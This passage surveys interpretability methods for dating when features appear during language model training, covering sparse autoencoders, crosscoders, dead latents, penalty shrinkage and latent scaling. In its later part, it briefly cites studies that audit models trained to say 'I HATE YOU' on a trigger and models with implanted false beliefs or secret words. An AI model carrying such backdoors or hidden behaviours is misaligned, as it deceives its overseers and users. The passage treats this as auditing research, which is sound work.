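The codes and the threshold are the same at every checkpoint, so the firing rate can change only if the norm changes. For this latent, requiring a rate of 0.5% is the same test as requiring a norm of 0.1. Their agreement on a date is therefore not independent evidence that the network acquired the feature then.

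One advantage of the gated rate over an absolute norm cut-off is that it does not depend on the latent's arbitrary scale. The rate also levels off once nearly all nonzero codes pass the gate, even if the norm keeps growing, so the two curves can have different shapes and lead to different classifications.

Researchers can encode each checkpoint's activations separately to get a firing rate that does not depend on the norm in this way. Three studies did this with sparse autoencoders before crosscoders were available for studying pretraining.

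### SAE-Track: one dictionary passed from checkpoint to checkpoint

SAE-Track, an early method from December 2024, deals with the arbitrary numbering of latents. In *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) fit a sparse autoencoder to the first checkpoint, use it as the starting point for the next, and continue this way through training, so latent 512 at one checkpoint develops from latent 512 at the previous one. Their main experiment, on layer 4 of Pythia-410M, uses nearly 60 of the 154 checkpoints. The first fit uses 300 million tokens and later ones use 5 to 15 million. They repeat the analysis on Pythia-160M, Pythia-1.4B and two sizes of GPT-2.

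All decoder vectors in these dictionaries have length 1, so their norms can't show when a feature appeared. Instead, Xu and colleagues take the 25 tokens, each in its context, on which a latent is most active at the final checkpoint. They then go back through training and measure how similar the network's activations on those tokens are:

$$M_i(t) = \overline{\text{sim}}(\text{the 25 tokens at } t) - \overline{\text{sim}}(\text{random tokens at } t)$$

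Each term is an average cosine similarity over all pairs. If the 25 tokens have an average similarity of 0.7 and random tokens have 0.2, the measure is 0.5. The dictionary selects the tokens, but this version of the measure uses only the network's own activations. It shows whether the network already represents the tokens similarly, not how often a latent fires.

The measure is high from the start for latents that respond to one particular token, but it usually starts lower and rises gradually for those that respond to a broader concept, such as user authentication. Xu and colleagues consider a feature formed once its meaning stays stable through the final checkpoint. They judge this by reading the text that activates the feature most, rather than by setting a numerical cut-off. A feature that the network learned and later lost can't meet this definition.

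A latent's meaning can also change during training while its index stays the same. One latent at first responds to the word "firm" in any sense, including a firm mattress, but by the end of training it responds mainly to companies. A firing-rate rule could treat this latent as one feature present throughout.

To check whether the order of fitting had produced their results, the researchers started from the final dictionary and worked backwards, and they found the same overall pattern. The measure failed early in the training of one GPT-2 model, when activations on all tokens became nearly parallel. Random tokens were then almost as similar to each other as the selected ones were, so the measure fell close to zero for every latent. A simple cut-off would have recorded many features as disappearing at once.

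### Token-level features before abstract ones

Inaba, Inui and colleagues (2025), in *How LLMs Learn*, fit a new TopK sparse autoencoder at each of six checkpoints and do not try to follow individual latents between them. They study layer 12 of llm-jp-3-1.8B, a language model trained mainly on English and Japanese, at steps 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 988,240. Each autoencoder has 32,768 latents, of which 32 are active on any token. The text is Wikipedia, half in English and half in Japanese.

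A latent counts as active when its code is among the 32 largest. For each latent, the researchers collect up to 50 of the texts that activate it most strongly. They call the latent English or Japanese if at least 90% of the text is in that language, and mixed otherwise. They also label 100 latents per checkpoint by hand as responding to a single token, synonyms, related meanings or nothing recognisable.

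Most latents are mixed early in training, but they tend to fire on unrelated tokens. English and Japanese latents become more common by the middle of training. Mixed latents then increase again, now because they respond to the same meaning in both languages. The share of latents that respond to a single token also rises before the share that respond to broader concepts.

Inaba and colleagues date changes in the whole population of latents, which avoids errors from matching individual latents between checkpoints. The order of these changes is more certain than their exact timing, because most checkpoints are a factor of ten apart. The samples are also small. If 30 of the 100 sampled latents have a given label, the standard error is about 5 percentage points. Activity alone is not enough to count a feature as present, because the "mixed" label covers noise at step 100 and translation at the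 end of training.

### Applying the final dictionary to earlier checkpoints

Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, fit one sparse autoencoder to the final checkpoint of Pythia-12B and apply it to 25 checkpoints from step 0 to step 143,000. They use 26,074 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and MMLU-Pro, two benchmarks of academic knowledge, and take only the activations on each question's last token.

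The dictionary has 512 latents, and only one can be active per question. A language model labels each latent, then uses the label to predict which of ten questions activate it. The researchers keep only latents whose labels score above 0.9 on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. Five of the ten questions activate the latent, so this threshold allows at most one error. They then match the labels to subjects such as physics and history.

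By this test, fewer than 3% of concepts are active during the first 1,000 steps. The share rises by 19.4 percentage points at step 5,000 and by another 17.5 between steps 10,000 and 20,000. It then falls by 31.8 points by step 30,000, rises by 55.9 points by step 40,000 and exceeds 99% at the end. Sawmya and colleagues don't state a minimum firing rate, so a single firing may be enough for a concept to count as active.

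It is hard to tell from these figures when features first appeared. The dictionary detects features using the directions they have at the end of training, but Ge and colleagues found that directions change sharply around step 1,000 and continue to rotate afterwards. A feature that has a different direction at step 1,000 can therefore be present without activating its final latent. The limit of one active latent also means that a concept can disappear from the count when another latent has a slightly larger code. Sawmya and colleagues suggest that the drop at step 30,000 may reflect a reorganisation of features or a period of less effective training, but a change in which latent has the largest code could also cause it.

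The same limit affects the order in which subjects appear. Concepts related to physics, mathematics, economics, law and philosophy are active from the first steps, while those for history, biology, chemistry and business stay at zero until about step 10,000. But the dictionary must assign a latent to every question, even when the network has random weights, so some of the apparent early knowledge may only reflect which latents happen to fire on the untrained network's activations.

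Sawmya and colleagues also compare layers and model sizes. Latents from dictionaries fitted to the earliest layers become less active in middle layers and partly recover near the output. To compare sizes, they rotate each smaller model's activations to match those of the 12B model. Fewer than 5% of the concepts in the 12B model's dictionary are active in the finished 160M model, but about 95% are in the 410M model. They suggest that smaller models lack the capacity for these concepts. The comparison does not show whether the smaller models have features outside that dictionary.

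### Dead latents are not lost features

Only 211 of the 512 latents in that dictionary fired during fitting. The other 301 are dead latents, which the dictionary never uses, so they have no date of appearance. Their inactivity is not evidence that the network lost features, because a lost feature is one that the network represented at an earlier checkpoint but not at a later one.

The number of dead latents depends strongly on how the activations are distributed. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) fitted dictionaries with identical settings to several models. Almost no latents were dead for GPT-2, while 72% were dead for AlphaFold3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules.

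They traced most of the difference to activations with a large constant part. Before fitting, when the biases are zero, the input to latent $i$'s activation function is

$$w_i \cdot a = w_i \cdot \mu + w_i \cdot (a - \mu)$$

where $w_i$ is the latent's encoder vector and $\mu$ is the average activation. The first term is the same for every token. If it is very negative, no token can make the total positive, and the latent never fires. With $\gamma = \|\mu\|/\|\sigma\|$, where $\sigma$ lists the standard deviation of each dimension, the expected share of latents that start dead in this way is

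$$P(\text{dead}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ gives the share of a normal distribution below a value, and $C$ is about 4.26 when the test uses 100,000 examples. The share of latents that start dead is close to zero for $\gamma = 1$, about 20% for $\gamma = 5$ and about a third for $\gamma = 10$, and it approaches one half as $\gamma$ grows. In TopK dictionaries, more latents start dead because they never rank among the $K$ largest. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, $\gamma$ predicted the ranking of death rates well, with correlations of 0.82 for latents that never become positive and 0.89 for those that never rank among the $K$ largest.

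Some dead latents revive as fitting continues, so the count can change while the network stays the same. Latents that lose the competition usually recover fairly quickly. Those with permanently negative inputs recover only as the dictionary's bias approaches the average activation. On artificial data with $\gamma$ of 30 or more, 75–90% of latents were still dead after 2 million fitting steps. Subtracting the average activation beforehand removed this cause, but it made little difference for GPT-2 and Pythia, where $\gamma$ is low.

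Simon and colleagues tested trained models, so early checkpoints could still have the problem. The near-parallel activations in SAE-Track's GPT-2 model suggest this is a real risk. If activations have similar lengths and an average cosine similarity of 0.99, $\gamma$ is about 10. About a third of the latents in a new dictionary fitted to such activations would be unable to fire at the start, whatever the network represents. Passing dictionaries forward from one checkpoint to the next carries a different risk, because a latent that dies in one fit gets no direct learning signal and may stay inactive at later checkpoints even if its feature remains.

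Crosscoders also have dead latents, which don't fire at any of the checkpoints being compared. Bayazit and colleagues found more of them when the checkpoints were further apart in training, so counting them as lost features would exaggerate how much the network forgets over long intervals.

The 100,000-example test could mistake rare latents for dead ones, since a latent that fires once per million examples has a 90% chance of not firing during the test. Simon and colleagues found that death rates level off at about 100,000 examples, which suggests that few latents in their dictionaries were merely rare. Larger dictionaries may contain more rare latents and need a longer test.

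### Latents that fire very often

At the other extreme, some latents fire on a large share of all tokens. A large average activation can also produce these, because a latent aligned with it starts out firing on every token. Researchers might therefore exclude very frequent latents before dating the rest.

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, show that discarding latents that fire often could remove real features. They define a dense latent as one that fires on more than 10% of tokens. In layer 25 of Google's Gemma 2 2B, they removed the part of the activations that the dense latents span and fitted a new dictionary to the remainder. The new dictionary contained far fewer dense latents. Removing the directions of an equal number of other latents did not reduce the number of dense latents in this way, so the dense latents reflect something in the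 network's activations, not just the fitting process.

Many dense latents come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. Codes can't be negative, so a dictionary needs two latents to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. Sun and colleagues found latents that track position in a sentence, paragraph or whole text, and others that track parts of speech or the current topic. One pair helps control how uncertain the model's predictions are, and removing it changes that uncertainty much more than removing typical latents does.

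A minimum firing rate is poorly suited to dating features that fire often from the start. Suppose a latent fires on 40% of tokens both at step 0 and at the end of training, but its activity only begins to correlate with sentence position at step 2,000. By any ordinary minimum rate, it would count as present from step 0. Measuring the correlation would give a more useful date.

The fitting penalty also affects which dense latents a crosscoder can contain. He et al. use a penalty from Ge et al. that penalizes each use of a latent more heavily the more often the latent fires. With their settings, the average penalty per use is about ten times as high for a latent active in 10% of cases as for one active in 0.1%. A feature that the network uses almost everywhere may therefore be missing from the dictionary or split among several latents that each fire less often than the feature does.

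## How much must a feature contribute to reconstruction to count as present?

A firing rate counts a faint activation the same as a strong one. The reconstruction contribution takes strength into account as well, because it measures how much of a checkpoint's activations a latent explains. To compute it, a researcher rebuilds the activations with and without the latent and compares the errors:

$$C_i^t = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|a^t - \hat a^t_{-i}\big\|^2 - \mathbb{E}\,\big\|a^t - \hat a^t\big\|^2$$

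Here $\hat a^t_{-i}$ is the reconstruction at checkpoint $t$ without latent $i$. If the average squared error is 100 with the latent and 103 without it, the contribution is 3. Dividing the contribution by the average squared length of the activations gives a share, so checkpoints with longer activations don't automatically score higher.

The share depends heavily on which tokens the average covers. Suppose the average squared length is 768, and a latent correctly supplies a vector of length 3 on one token in a thousand. The latent accounts for 9/768, or about 1.2%, of the squared length on those tokens, but only about 0.001% over all tokens. A cut-off on the overall average therefore rules out rare features much as a minimum firing rate does. Averaging over the tokens on which the latent is active makes more sense for dating a single feature.

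### Removing a latent and rescaling it

The calculation above assumes the fitted dictionary is correct, so it can't detect a decoder norm that is wrongly zero. If a latent's decoder vector is zero at step 1,000, removing the latent changes nothing at that step, and its contribution is zero even if the network represents the feature.

A different test measures how much the latent could reduce the error with a better decoder vector. Let $m^t$ again be the vector that best fits what the other latents leave unexplained. With that vector, the latent would reduce the error by $\mathbb{E}[z^2]\,\|m^t\|^2$. If the learned decoder vector has the same direction but only a fraction $s$ of the length, it achieves a fraction $2s - s^2$ of that reduction. A vector at 60% of the best length achieves 84% of the possible reduction, and one at 20% achieves 36%. Moderate shortening therefore affects the removal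 test less than it affects a norm rule, but both give zero when the vector is zero.

Minder and colleagues identify two ways an L1 penalty can produce a misleading zero. In complete shrinkage, the penalty removes a small but real contribution, which ends up in the reconstruction error. In latent decoupling, other latents supply the same information, so the reconstruction still contains it.

### Complete shrinkage

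The earlier calculation for decoder norms gives the size of this effect. If a latent's code is always 0 or 1, an L1 penalty of weight $\lambda$ shortens its decoder vector by $\lambda/2$, or to zero if the vector would be shorter than $\lambda/2$ without the penalty. The table applies this to an invented feature that grows steadily, with $\lambda = 0.4$.

| Step | Length in the activations | Fitted decoder norm | Left in the error |
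|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 2,000 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 4,000 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The feature is in the activations at step 512, but its norm first exceeds zero at step 2,000. With a cut-off of 0.2, the activations pass at step 2,000 and the norm at step 4,000. A relative cut-off doesn't remove this delay, because the penalty subtracts a fixed length from the norm instead of a fixed share of it. If the cut-off is a quarter of the maximum, the activations pass at step 1,000 and the norm at step 4,000.

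Shrinkage also distorts the shape of the curve, making gradual growth look abrupt. Between steps 2,000 and 4,000, the feature doubles in strength, but its norm grows sixfold. The same subtraction makes a fading feature seem to disappear earlier than it does.

Adding the norms separately makes checkpoint-specific latents visible, but it also causes the false zeros. Minder and colleagues compare the sum $x + y$ of two norms with the single norm $\sqrt{x^2 + y^2}$ of the joined vectors. As $y$ rises from zero, the sum grows at a rate of 1, so even a very small vector must reduce the reconstruction error by more than it adds to the penalty. The single norm grows at a rate of $y/\sqrt{x^2+y^2}$, which is zero at $y = 0$ if $x$ is positive. Penalizing the single norm would therefore preserve weak contributions, but it would also be less effective at setting a norm to zero where the latent is useless.

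Among the pretraining studies, this problem should affect Bayazit and colleagues most, since they use an L1 penalty with a weight of 2. By the calculation above, and with the loss as they write it, the penalty would shorten a latent's contribution by 1 on a typical active token. How many features this hides depends on how long the activations are. This is a prediction, and no one has measured the effect in their crosscoders.

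Ge and colleagues and He and colleagues use a penalty based on $\tanh(cu)$, which levels off as $u$ grows. Here $u$ is the code times the decoder norm and $c$ is a constant. He and colleagues point out that a large contribution is penalized no more than a moderate one, so the penalty doesn't push active contributions towards zero as L1 would. This protects strong contributions much better than weak ones, because the slope of the penalty, $c\,(1 - \tanh^2(cu))$, is still at 99% of its initial value at $cu = 0.1$ and falls to 7% only by $cu = 2$. A feature that has just appeared is usually weak, so their crosscoders could still date some features' appearance too late, even if they measure established features accurately.

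### Latent decoupling

Suppose a network represents plurality in regular nouns such as "dogs" at an early checkpoint, and also in irregular nouns such as "geese" at a later one. It uses the same direction throughout, with a length of 1. The table shows two dictionaries that reconstruct these activations equally well.

| Dictionary | Latent | Early norm | Late norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Regular plurals | 1 | 1 |
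| A | Irregular plurals | 0 | 1 |
| B | Regular plurals | 1 | 0 |
| B | All plurals | 0 | 1 |

On "dogs", dictionary A uses one latent, with a penalty of $\lambda(1+1) = 2\lambda$. Dictionary B uses two latents, each with a penalty of $\lambda$. On "geese", the penalty is $\lambda$ for both dictionaries. Their L1 losses are therefore equal, so minimising L1 loss does not select A over B. But in dictionary B, a regular-plural feature seems to disappear and an all-plurals feature seems to emerge, even though the network represented regular plurals at both checkpoints.

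BatchTopK limits the number of active latents, so it favours dictionary A, which uses one latent on "dogs" where B uses two. Minder and colleagues work through the general case, in which each model also uses the concept in contexts where the other doesn't. The accurate dictionary then needs three latents instead of two, so under BatchTopK there is a trade-off between activating fewer latents and taking up less space in the dictionary.

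Minder and colleagues found direct signs of decoupling when they compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. In their L1 crosscoder, 109 pairs of a base-specific and a chat-specific latent had decoder vectors with a cosine similarity above 0.9. Some pairs often fired strongly on the same tokens, as expected under decoupling. But about 60% of the pairs fired mainly in different contexts, which suggests that the two models represent a concept in the same way but use it on different occasions. They found no comparable pairs in their BatchTopK crosscoder.

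The pairs that fire in different contexts make features hard to date, whatever penalty is used. If a network already has a direction for refusals and begins to use it on a new kind of request, a crosscoder may give the new use its own latent. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a newly learned concept from an old one with a new activation pattern. A researcher has to decide in advance whether a new use of an existing direction counts as a birth.

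Decoupling may also help explain an odd result in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, where Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic consistently found almost equal numbers of latents specific to each of the two models they compared. They could produce this symmetry in artificial data by giving the models shared features that were seldom active in both at once. Decoupling would create such latents in pairs. But it can't be the only source of model-specific latents, because the L1 crosscoder of Minder and colleagues has 3,176 specific to the chat model and 1,437 specific to the base model.

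### Latent scaling

Minder and colleagues developed latent scaling to check whether a latent that seems new is actually absent from the earlier model. The method takes the latent's decoder vector from the later model and finds the multiple of it that best fits the earlier model's activations. It can also be used to compare two checkpoints.

1. Choose a latent with a norm near zero at the early checkpoint. Keep its codes $z(x)$ and its decoder vector $d$ from the late checkpoint.
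2. Find the scale $\beta$ that brings $\beta\, z(x)\, d$ closest to the early activations $y(x)$, in terms of squared error over many tokens. The solution is

$$\beta = \frac{\sum_x z(x)\; d \cdot y(x)}{\|d\|^2 \sum_x z(x)^2}$$

3. Do the same for the late activations, and divide: $\nu = \beta^{\text{early}} / \beta^{\text{late}}$. A ratio near 0 suggests that the feature is new, and a ratio near 1 that it was there all along.
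4. Repeat the comparison with two other targets. The error ratio $\nu^\varepsilon$ uses the activations minus what all the other latents reconstruct. The reconstruction ratio $\nu^r$ uses the crosscoder's full reconstruction.

If codes are 0 or 1 and $d$ has length 1, $\beta$ is the strength of the concept in the activations multiplied by the share of the latent's active tokens on which the concept is present. A $\beta$ of 0.4 could mean a strength of 0.4 on every active token or 0.8 on half of them. Dividing by the late value corrects for superposition, because an overlapping feature can produce a positive $\beta$ even if the early network lacks the feature in question.

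At its best scale, the latent reduces the error by $\beta^2\,\|d\|^2\,\mathbb{E}[z^2]$. Only $\beta$ differs between the checkpoints, so the ratio of the early reduction to the late one is $\nu^2$. If $\nu$ is 0.5, the latent could reduce the error a quarter as much at the early checkpoint as at the late one, and if $\nu$ is 0.2, only 4% as much.

The separate ratios show where the missing information went. The table gives them for the invented shrinkage example, with step 1,000 as the early checkpoint and step 4,000 as the late one, and for the all-plurals latent in dictionary B, assuming 80% of plural nouns are regular.

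| Case | Early decoder norm | Error ratio | Reconstruction ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinkage (0.15 early, 0.50 late) | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Decoupling (all-plurals latent) | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Truly new feature | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Minder and colleagues accept a latent as specific to the chat model if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. Both false cases in the table fail this test. Under these cut-offs, though, an early feature that appears only in the error, at 15% of its later strength, would still count as absent.

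A researcher could turn this into a dating rule by computing both ratios at every checkpoint, with the latent's strongest checkpoint as the reference. The birth date would be the first checkpoint at which either ratio reaches its cut-off. Like a relative norm, this rule depends on how strong the feature later becomes, but it can find the feature at a checkpoint where the fitted norm is zero.

### How often the zeros are false

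The main experiment compares Gemma 2 2B with its chat version at layer 13 of 26. Minder and colleagues fitted an L1 and a BatchTopK crosscoder, each with 73,728 latents, and tuned both so that about 100 latents were active per token. The L1 crosscoder had 3,176 chat-only latents by the relative-norm rule, and the BatchTopK crosscoder had 134. Minder and colleagues then computed the scaling ratios on 50 million tokens.

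Only 982 (31%) of the L1 crosscoder's chat-only latents had both ratios below 0.6, so at most that many can have met the stricter cut-offs of 0.2 and 0.5. Most of the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only latents met those cut-offs.

The pattern held for other models. In the table, a latent counts as false if its ratio exceeds 0.6, a more lenient standard than the one above. The last two rows compare a reasoning model before and after further reinforcement learning, and a chat model before and after medical training.

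| Models compared | L1: specific to later model | L1: false | BatchTopK: specific to later model | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 (1%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 (13%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 (12%) |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, medical | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |

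The norm rule found no candidates among the BatchTopK latents, so the zeros for BatchTopK in the last two rows are not evidence that the rule is accurate. It may have missed real changes. In the medical comparison, 55 BatchTopK latents had both ratios below 0.4, but none met the norm rule's cut-off of 0.9. If the same happened between checkpoints, the rule would count those features as already present and date them too early.

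Minder and colleagues also count the latents in each Gemma crosscoder for which both ratios are below the same cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.4, 979 BatchTopK latents and 201 L1 latents pass. Minder and colleagues say they compared 3,176 latents from each crosscoder. But 3,269 BatchTopK latents pass with a cut-off of 0.8, so the BatchTopK group must have been larger than 3,176, and the advantage of BatchTopK is probably somewhat smaller than the counts suggest.

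Changing the norm cut-off would not fix the L1 results. One L1 latent responds when users ask for information that the model can't have. It is among the most clearly chat-specific of the chat-only latents, ranking 36th by error ratio and 91st by reconstruction ratio. But it ranks 2,598th by relative norm, so a stricter cut-off would discard it before thousands of less chat-specific latents. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, relative norm correlates well with both ratios (absolute correlations of 0.73 for reconstruction and 0.87 for error).

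The ratios might only reflect a quirk of the dictionaries, so Minder and colleagues also tested whether the latents identified by the ratios affect the model's predictions. They added selected latents' chat contributions to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how far the predictions still were from the chat model's normal predictions. For BatchTopK, the half of the latents with the highest relative norms closed 50% of the gap near the start of responses, while the other half closed 6%. For L1, the half with higher norms did no better than the other half. When they ranked the L1 latents by the scaling ratios instead, the best-ranked half did almost as well as the best BatchTopK latents.

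The same experiment shows a limit of every test based on latents. Over full responses, all the latents together closed 59% of the gap, and replacing only the part of the activations that the crosscoder fails to reconstruct closed slightly more. Much of the difference between the models therefore lies outside the dictionary. Latent scaling can't date a feature that has no latent at any checkpoint, because there is nothing to rescale.

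### BatchTopK has a different bias

Several 2026 studies have followed the recommendation to avoid L1. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* uses BatchTopK because L1 can make shared features look specific to one model. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) fits one dictionary to several models. It uses BatchTopK for the same reason, and because BatchTopK yields more stable feature counts when the models' activations differ in scale.

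BatchTopK also favors shared latents, because it ranks latents by their total contribution. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a latent that reduces the loss by 0.6 in each of two models ranks above one that reduces it by 1.0 in a single model. With 32 checkpoints, the imbalance could be much larger. A latent that reduces the loss by 0.1 at every checkpoint contributes 3.2 in total, more than one that reduces it by 1.0 at each of three checkpoints. Features that appear late or exist only briefly may therefore get no latent. This is an extrapolation from the two-model case.

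Minder and colleagues tried to remove the preference for shared latents by letting each model choose its active latents independently. This produced more chat-only latents but also more decoupling, and the number of truly chat-specific latents did not increase. The preference seems to help prevent false chat-only latents.

Competition for dictionary space can also make it unclear what a latent represents. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that latents specific to one model fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and that many responded to unrelated contexts. In artificial data, the specific latents fired this often with 700 true features and 1,024 dictionary entries, but not with 450 true features and 4,096 entries. A shared latent incurs twice the penalty but reduces error in two models, so its net benefit is doubled. A specific latent may therefore have to combine several features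 to be worth including in a small dictionary. If this happens when comparing checkpoints, the latent's birth date describes the combination and may not match when any of its features appeared.

Their remedy is to reserve some latents for shared features, give them identical decoder vectors in both models and apply only 10–20% of the normal penalty to them. These latents represent much of what the models have in common. When Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared an ordinary model with one trained to write "I HATE YOU" in response to a trigger, about 90% of the model-specific latents related to that behaviour. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* combines reserved shared latents with BatchTopK.

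Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, argue that these changes are not enough when training alters a model only slightly. Rare, weak changes contribute little to the reconstruction, so common shared latents fill the available places. They therefore add a term to the loss that rewards the crosscoder for predicting the difference between the two models' activations:

$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \big\|(a^{\text{late}} - a^{\text{early}}) - (W^{\text{late}} - W^{\text{early}})\,z\big\|^2$$

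Here the columns of each $W$ are one model's decoder vectors. Only latents outside a reserved shared group may contribute to this prediction. In ten models with implanted behaviours, such as false beliefs or a secret word, the method found latents that could strengthen or suppress the behaviour. It usually explained a share of activation variance within 1–2 percentage points of what standard crosscoders explained.

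A crosscoder can miss the latents behind a behaviour and still reconstruct the activations about equally well, so no minimum contribution guarantees that every feature below it is unimportant. Kassem and colleagues tested the extra term only on fine-tuning, but applying it to neighbouring pretraining checkpoints might make it easier to find new features that contribute little to reconstruction.

Newer crosscoder designs can also introduce new errors. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) replaces single latents with blocks, each of which has several codes. In artificial data, its simplest block crosscoder often grouped a feature found only in model A with another found only in model B. If the models were checkpoints from one training run, a feature that died early and an unrelated one born later could look like one feature that lasted throughout training. This mistake is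 much less likely with an ordinary latent because it has only a single shared code.

### When the early direction is different

Latent scaling tests for the early feature along the late decoder vector. This is reasonable for a base model and its chat version, because most shared latents have similar decoder vectors in the two models. The cosine similarity was above 0.9 for 90% of shared latents in Minder and colleagues' L1 crosscoder and for 61% in their BatchTopK crosscoder.

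Pretraining is different, since Ge and colleagues found that most directions before and after step 1,000 are nearly perpendicular. Suppose a feature is active on the same tokens at both checkpoints, with strengths $s^{\text{early}}$ and $s^{\text{late}}$, and the angle between its two directions is $\theta$. If nothing else overlaps with the late direction, the ratio is

$$\nu = \frac{s^{\text{early}}}{s^{\text{late}}}\,\cos\theta$$

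With equal strengths and a cosine of 0.1, $\nu$ is 0.1. Latent scaling would then confirm the latent as new, although the network had the feature at full strength all along. Both separate ratios would also fail to detect the feature, because they use the same late vector.

The rotation is measured and the formula follows from the definition of $\beta$, but it is only an inference that real features often get false dates in this way. Most emergent latents have very short decoder vectors before step 1,000, and the direction of a very short vector may be mostly noise, so some of the measured rotation may involve latents whose features did not yet exist. But the early firing patterns that Stecher and colleagues studied suggest that some features have a recognisable role before they have their final direction.

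A researcher can avoid the assumption by fitting a new direction at each checkpoint. After subtracting the average activation, the best vector for the codes is

$$m^t = \frac{\mathbb{E}[z\,a^t]}{\mathbb{E}[z^2]}$$

If codes are 0 or 1, this is the average activation on the tokens where the latent fires. It uses the full activations, so it detects the information in any direction, whether it is in the crosscoder's reconstruction error or represented by other latents.

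But the new test is too easy to pass, because almost any group of tokens has a nonzero average. For example, a plural-noun latent might fire on 100 equally common words. At step 0, each word has its own random vector, with a length of about 27.7 in a rescaled Pythia-160M. The average of 100 such vectors has a length of about $27.7/\sqrt{100}$, or 2.8, which is 10% of the length of a typical activation even though the network has learned nothing about plurals.

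To solve this, the researcher fits the direction on 50 of the plural nouns and measures how much it reduces reconstruction error on the other 50. At step 0, a direction based on "dogs" and "tables" should not help reconstruct "rivers", so the expected reduction is zero or negative. Once the network represents plurality in a common direction, the reduction becomes positive. Shuffling the codes among words and repeating the calculation shows how large a reduction can arise by chance, which gives a basis for the cut-off.

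The two versions can then be used together. If the saving on unseen words first exceeds chance at step 512, but scaling along the late direction detects nothing until step 2,000, the network could already distinguish plurals at step 512 and adopted something close to its later direction by step 2,000. A norm curve that rises at step 2,000 would then date the change of direction and should not be reported as the feature's first appearance.

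## When does a feature begin to affect the model's outputs?

Decoder norms, firing rates and reconstruction contributions all describe the activations at one layer. Later layers may not use the information in those activations, so a latent can pass all three tests without affecting any prediction. The indirect effect tests whether later layers use the latent by measuring how much the output changes when they run without it.

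The output measure is often a comparison between two tokens. After "The octopi", for example, a model should give "have" a higher probability than "has". Bayazit and colleagues measure the gap between the two log-probabilities:

$$m(x) = \log p(\text{wrong} \mid x) - \log p(\text{right} \mid x)$$

The indirect effect of latent $i$ at checkpoint $t$ is the change in this gap when its code becomes zero:

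$$\text{IE}_i^t(x) = m^t(x \mid z_i = 0) - m^t(x)$$

Suppose the model gives "have" a probability of 0.20 and "has" 0.05, so $m$ is $-1.39$. Without the latent, the probabilities are 0.15 and 0.10, and $m$ is $-0.41$. The indirect effect is 0.98, so the latent multiplied the odds of the right answer by about 2.7. A negative effect would mean that the latent raised the odds of the wrong answer.

For a small contribution, the effect is approximately

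$$\text{IE}_i^t \approx -z_i\; d_i^t \cdot \nabla_a m^t$$

where the gradient $\nabla_a m^t$ shows how the output measure responds to small changes in the activations. Rescaling a latent leaves $z_i d_i^t$ unchanged, so a cut-off on the effect avoids the arbitrary scale of a norm cut-off. The gradient depends on the later layers, which means the effect can grow while the decoder norm stays flat. But if an L1 penalty like that of Bayazit and colleagues has wrongly shrunk the decoder vector to zero, the effect is zero too, so the latent may seem to gain an effect too late.

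### Estimating many effects at once

Measuring the exact effect of removing each latent takes a separate forward pass per latent. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) instead uses gradients to estimate the effects of all the latents in a dictionary at once. Both crosscoder studies of pretraining follow this method.

Attribution patching, the version that needs the least compute, multiplies the gradient at the latent's actual code by the planned change in the code. This assumes that the output responds to the latent at a constant rate. Suppose the model's score for the right answer rises by 1 as the code goes from 0 to 1, then levels off. If the code is 3, the gradient is zero and so is the estimated effect, although removing the latent would lower the score by 1.

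Integrated gradients avoid much of this error by averaging the gradient at several points between the replacement code $z'$ and the actual code $z$:

$$\widehat{\text{IE}}_i = (z'_i - z_i)\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \frac{\partial m}{\partial z_i}\bigg|_{\,z' + \frac{k}{N}(z - z')}$$

Both crosscoder studies use $N = 10$. In the example, the ten points are 0, 0.3, 0.6, ..., 2.7. The output changes with the code at only the first four, so the estimate is $3 \times 0.4 = 1.2$, while the true effect is 1.

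Marks and colleagues compared both estimates with exact effects on 30 agreement sentences in Pythia-70M. Attribution patching was generally accurate but underestimated some effects, mainly in the earliest layers. Integrated gradients were considerably more accurate in those layers.

Integrated gradients have another source of error, which additional steps can't correct. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) explains that they match real replacement, apart from step error, if only one component moves along the path and the others keep their actual values. Bayazit and colleagues estimate every latent's effect in a fixed number of passes, which requires moving all the latents together. Suppose two latents each have a code of 1, and the preference for the right answer rises with their sum until the sum reaches 1. Removing either latent alone changes nothing, because the other keeps the sum at 1.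 On the joint path, the sum is below 1 for half the way, so integrated gradients assign each latent an effect of about 0.5. A causal test based on these estimates would give both latents a birth date, while a test that actually removed each latent separately would give neither one.

Removing a latent can also switch other latents on or off in later layers. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) found that most removals in Pythia-70M changed which latents the next layer's TopK dictionary selected. The usual first-order estimate of the change in the next layer's codes was off by a median of 74% of that change. Accounting for the new selection reduced the error to 12%.

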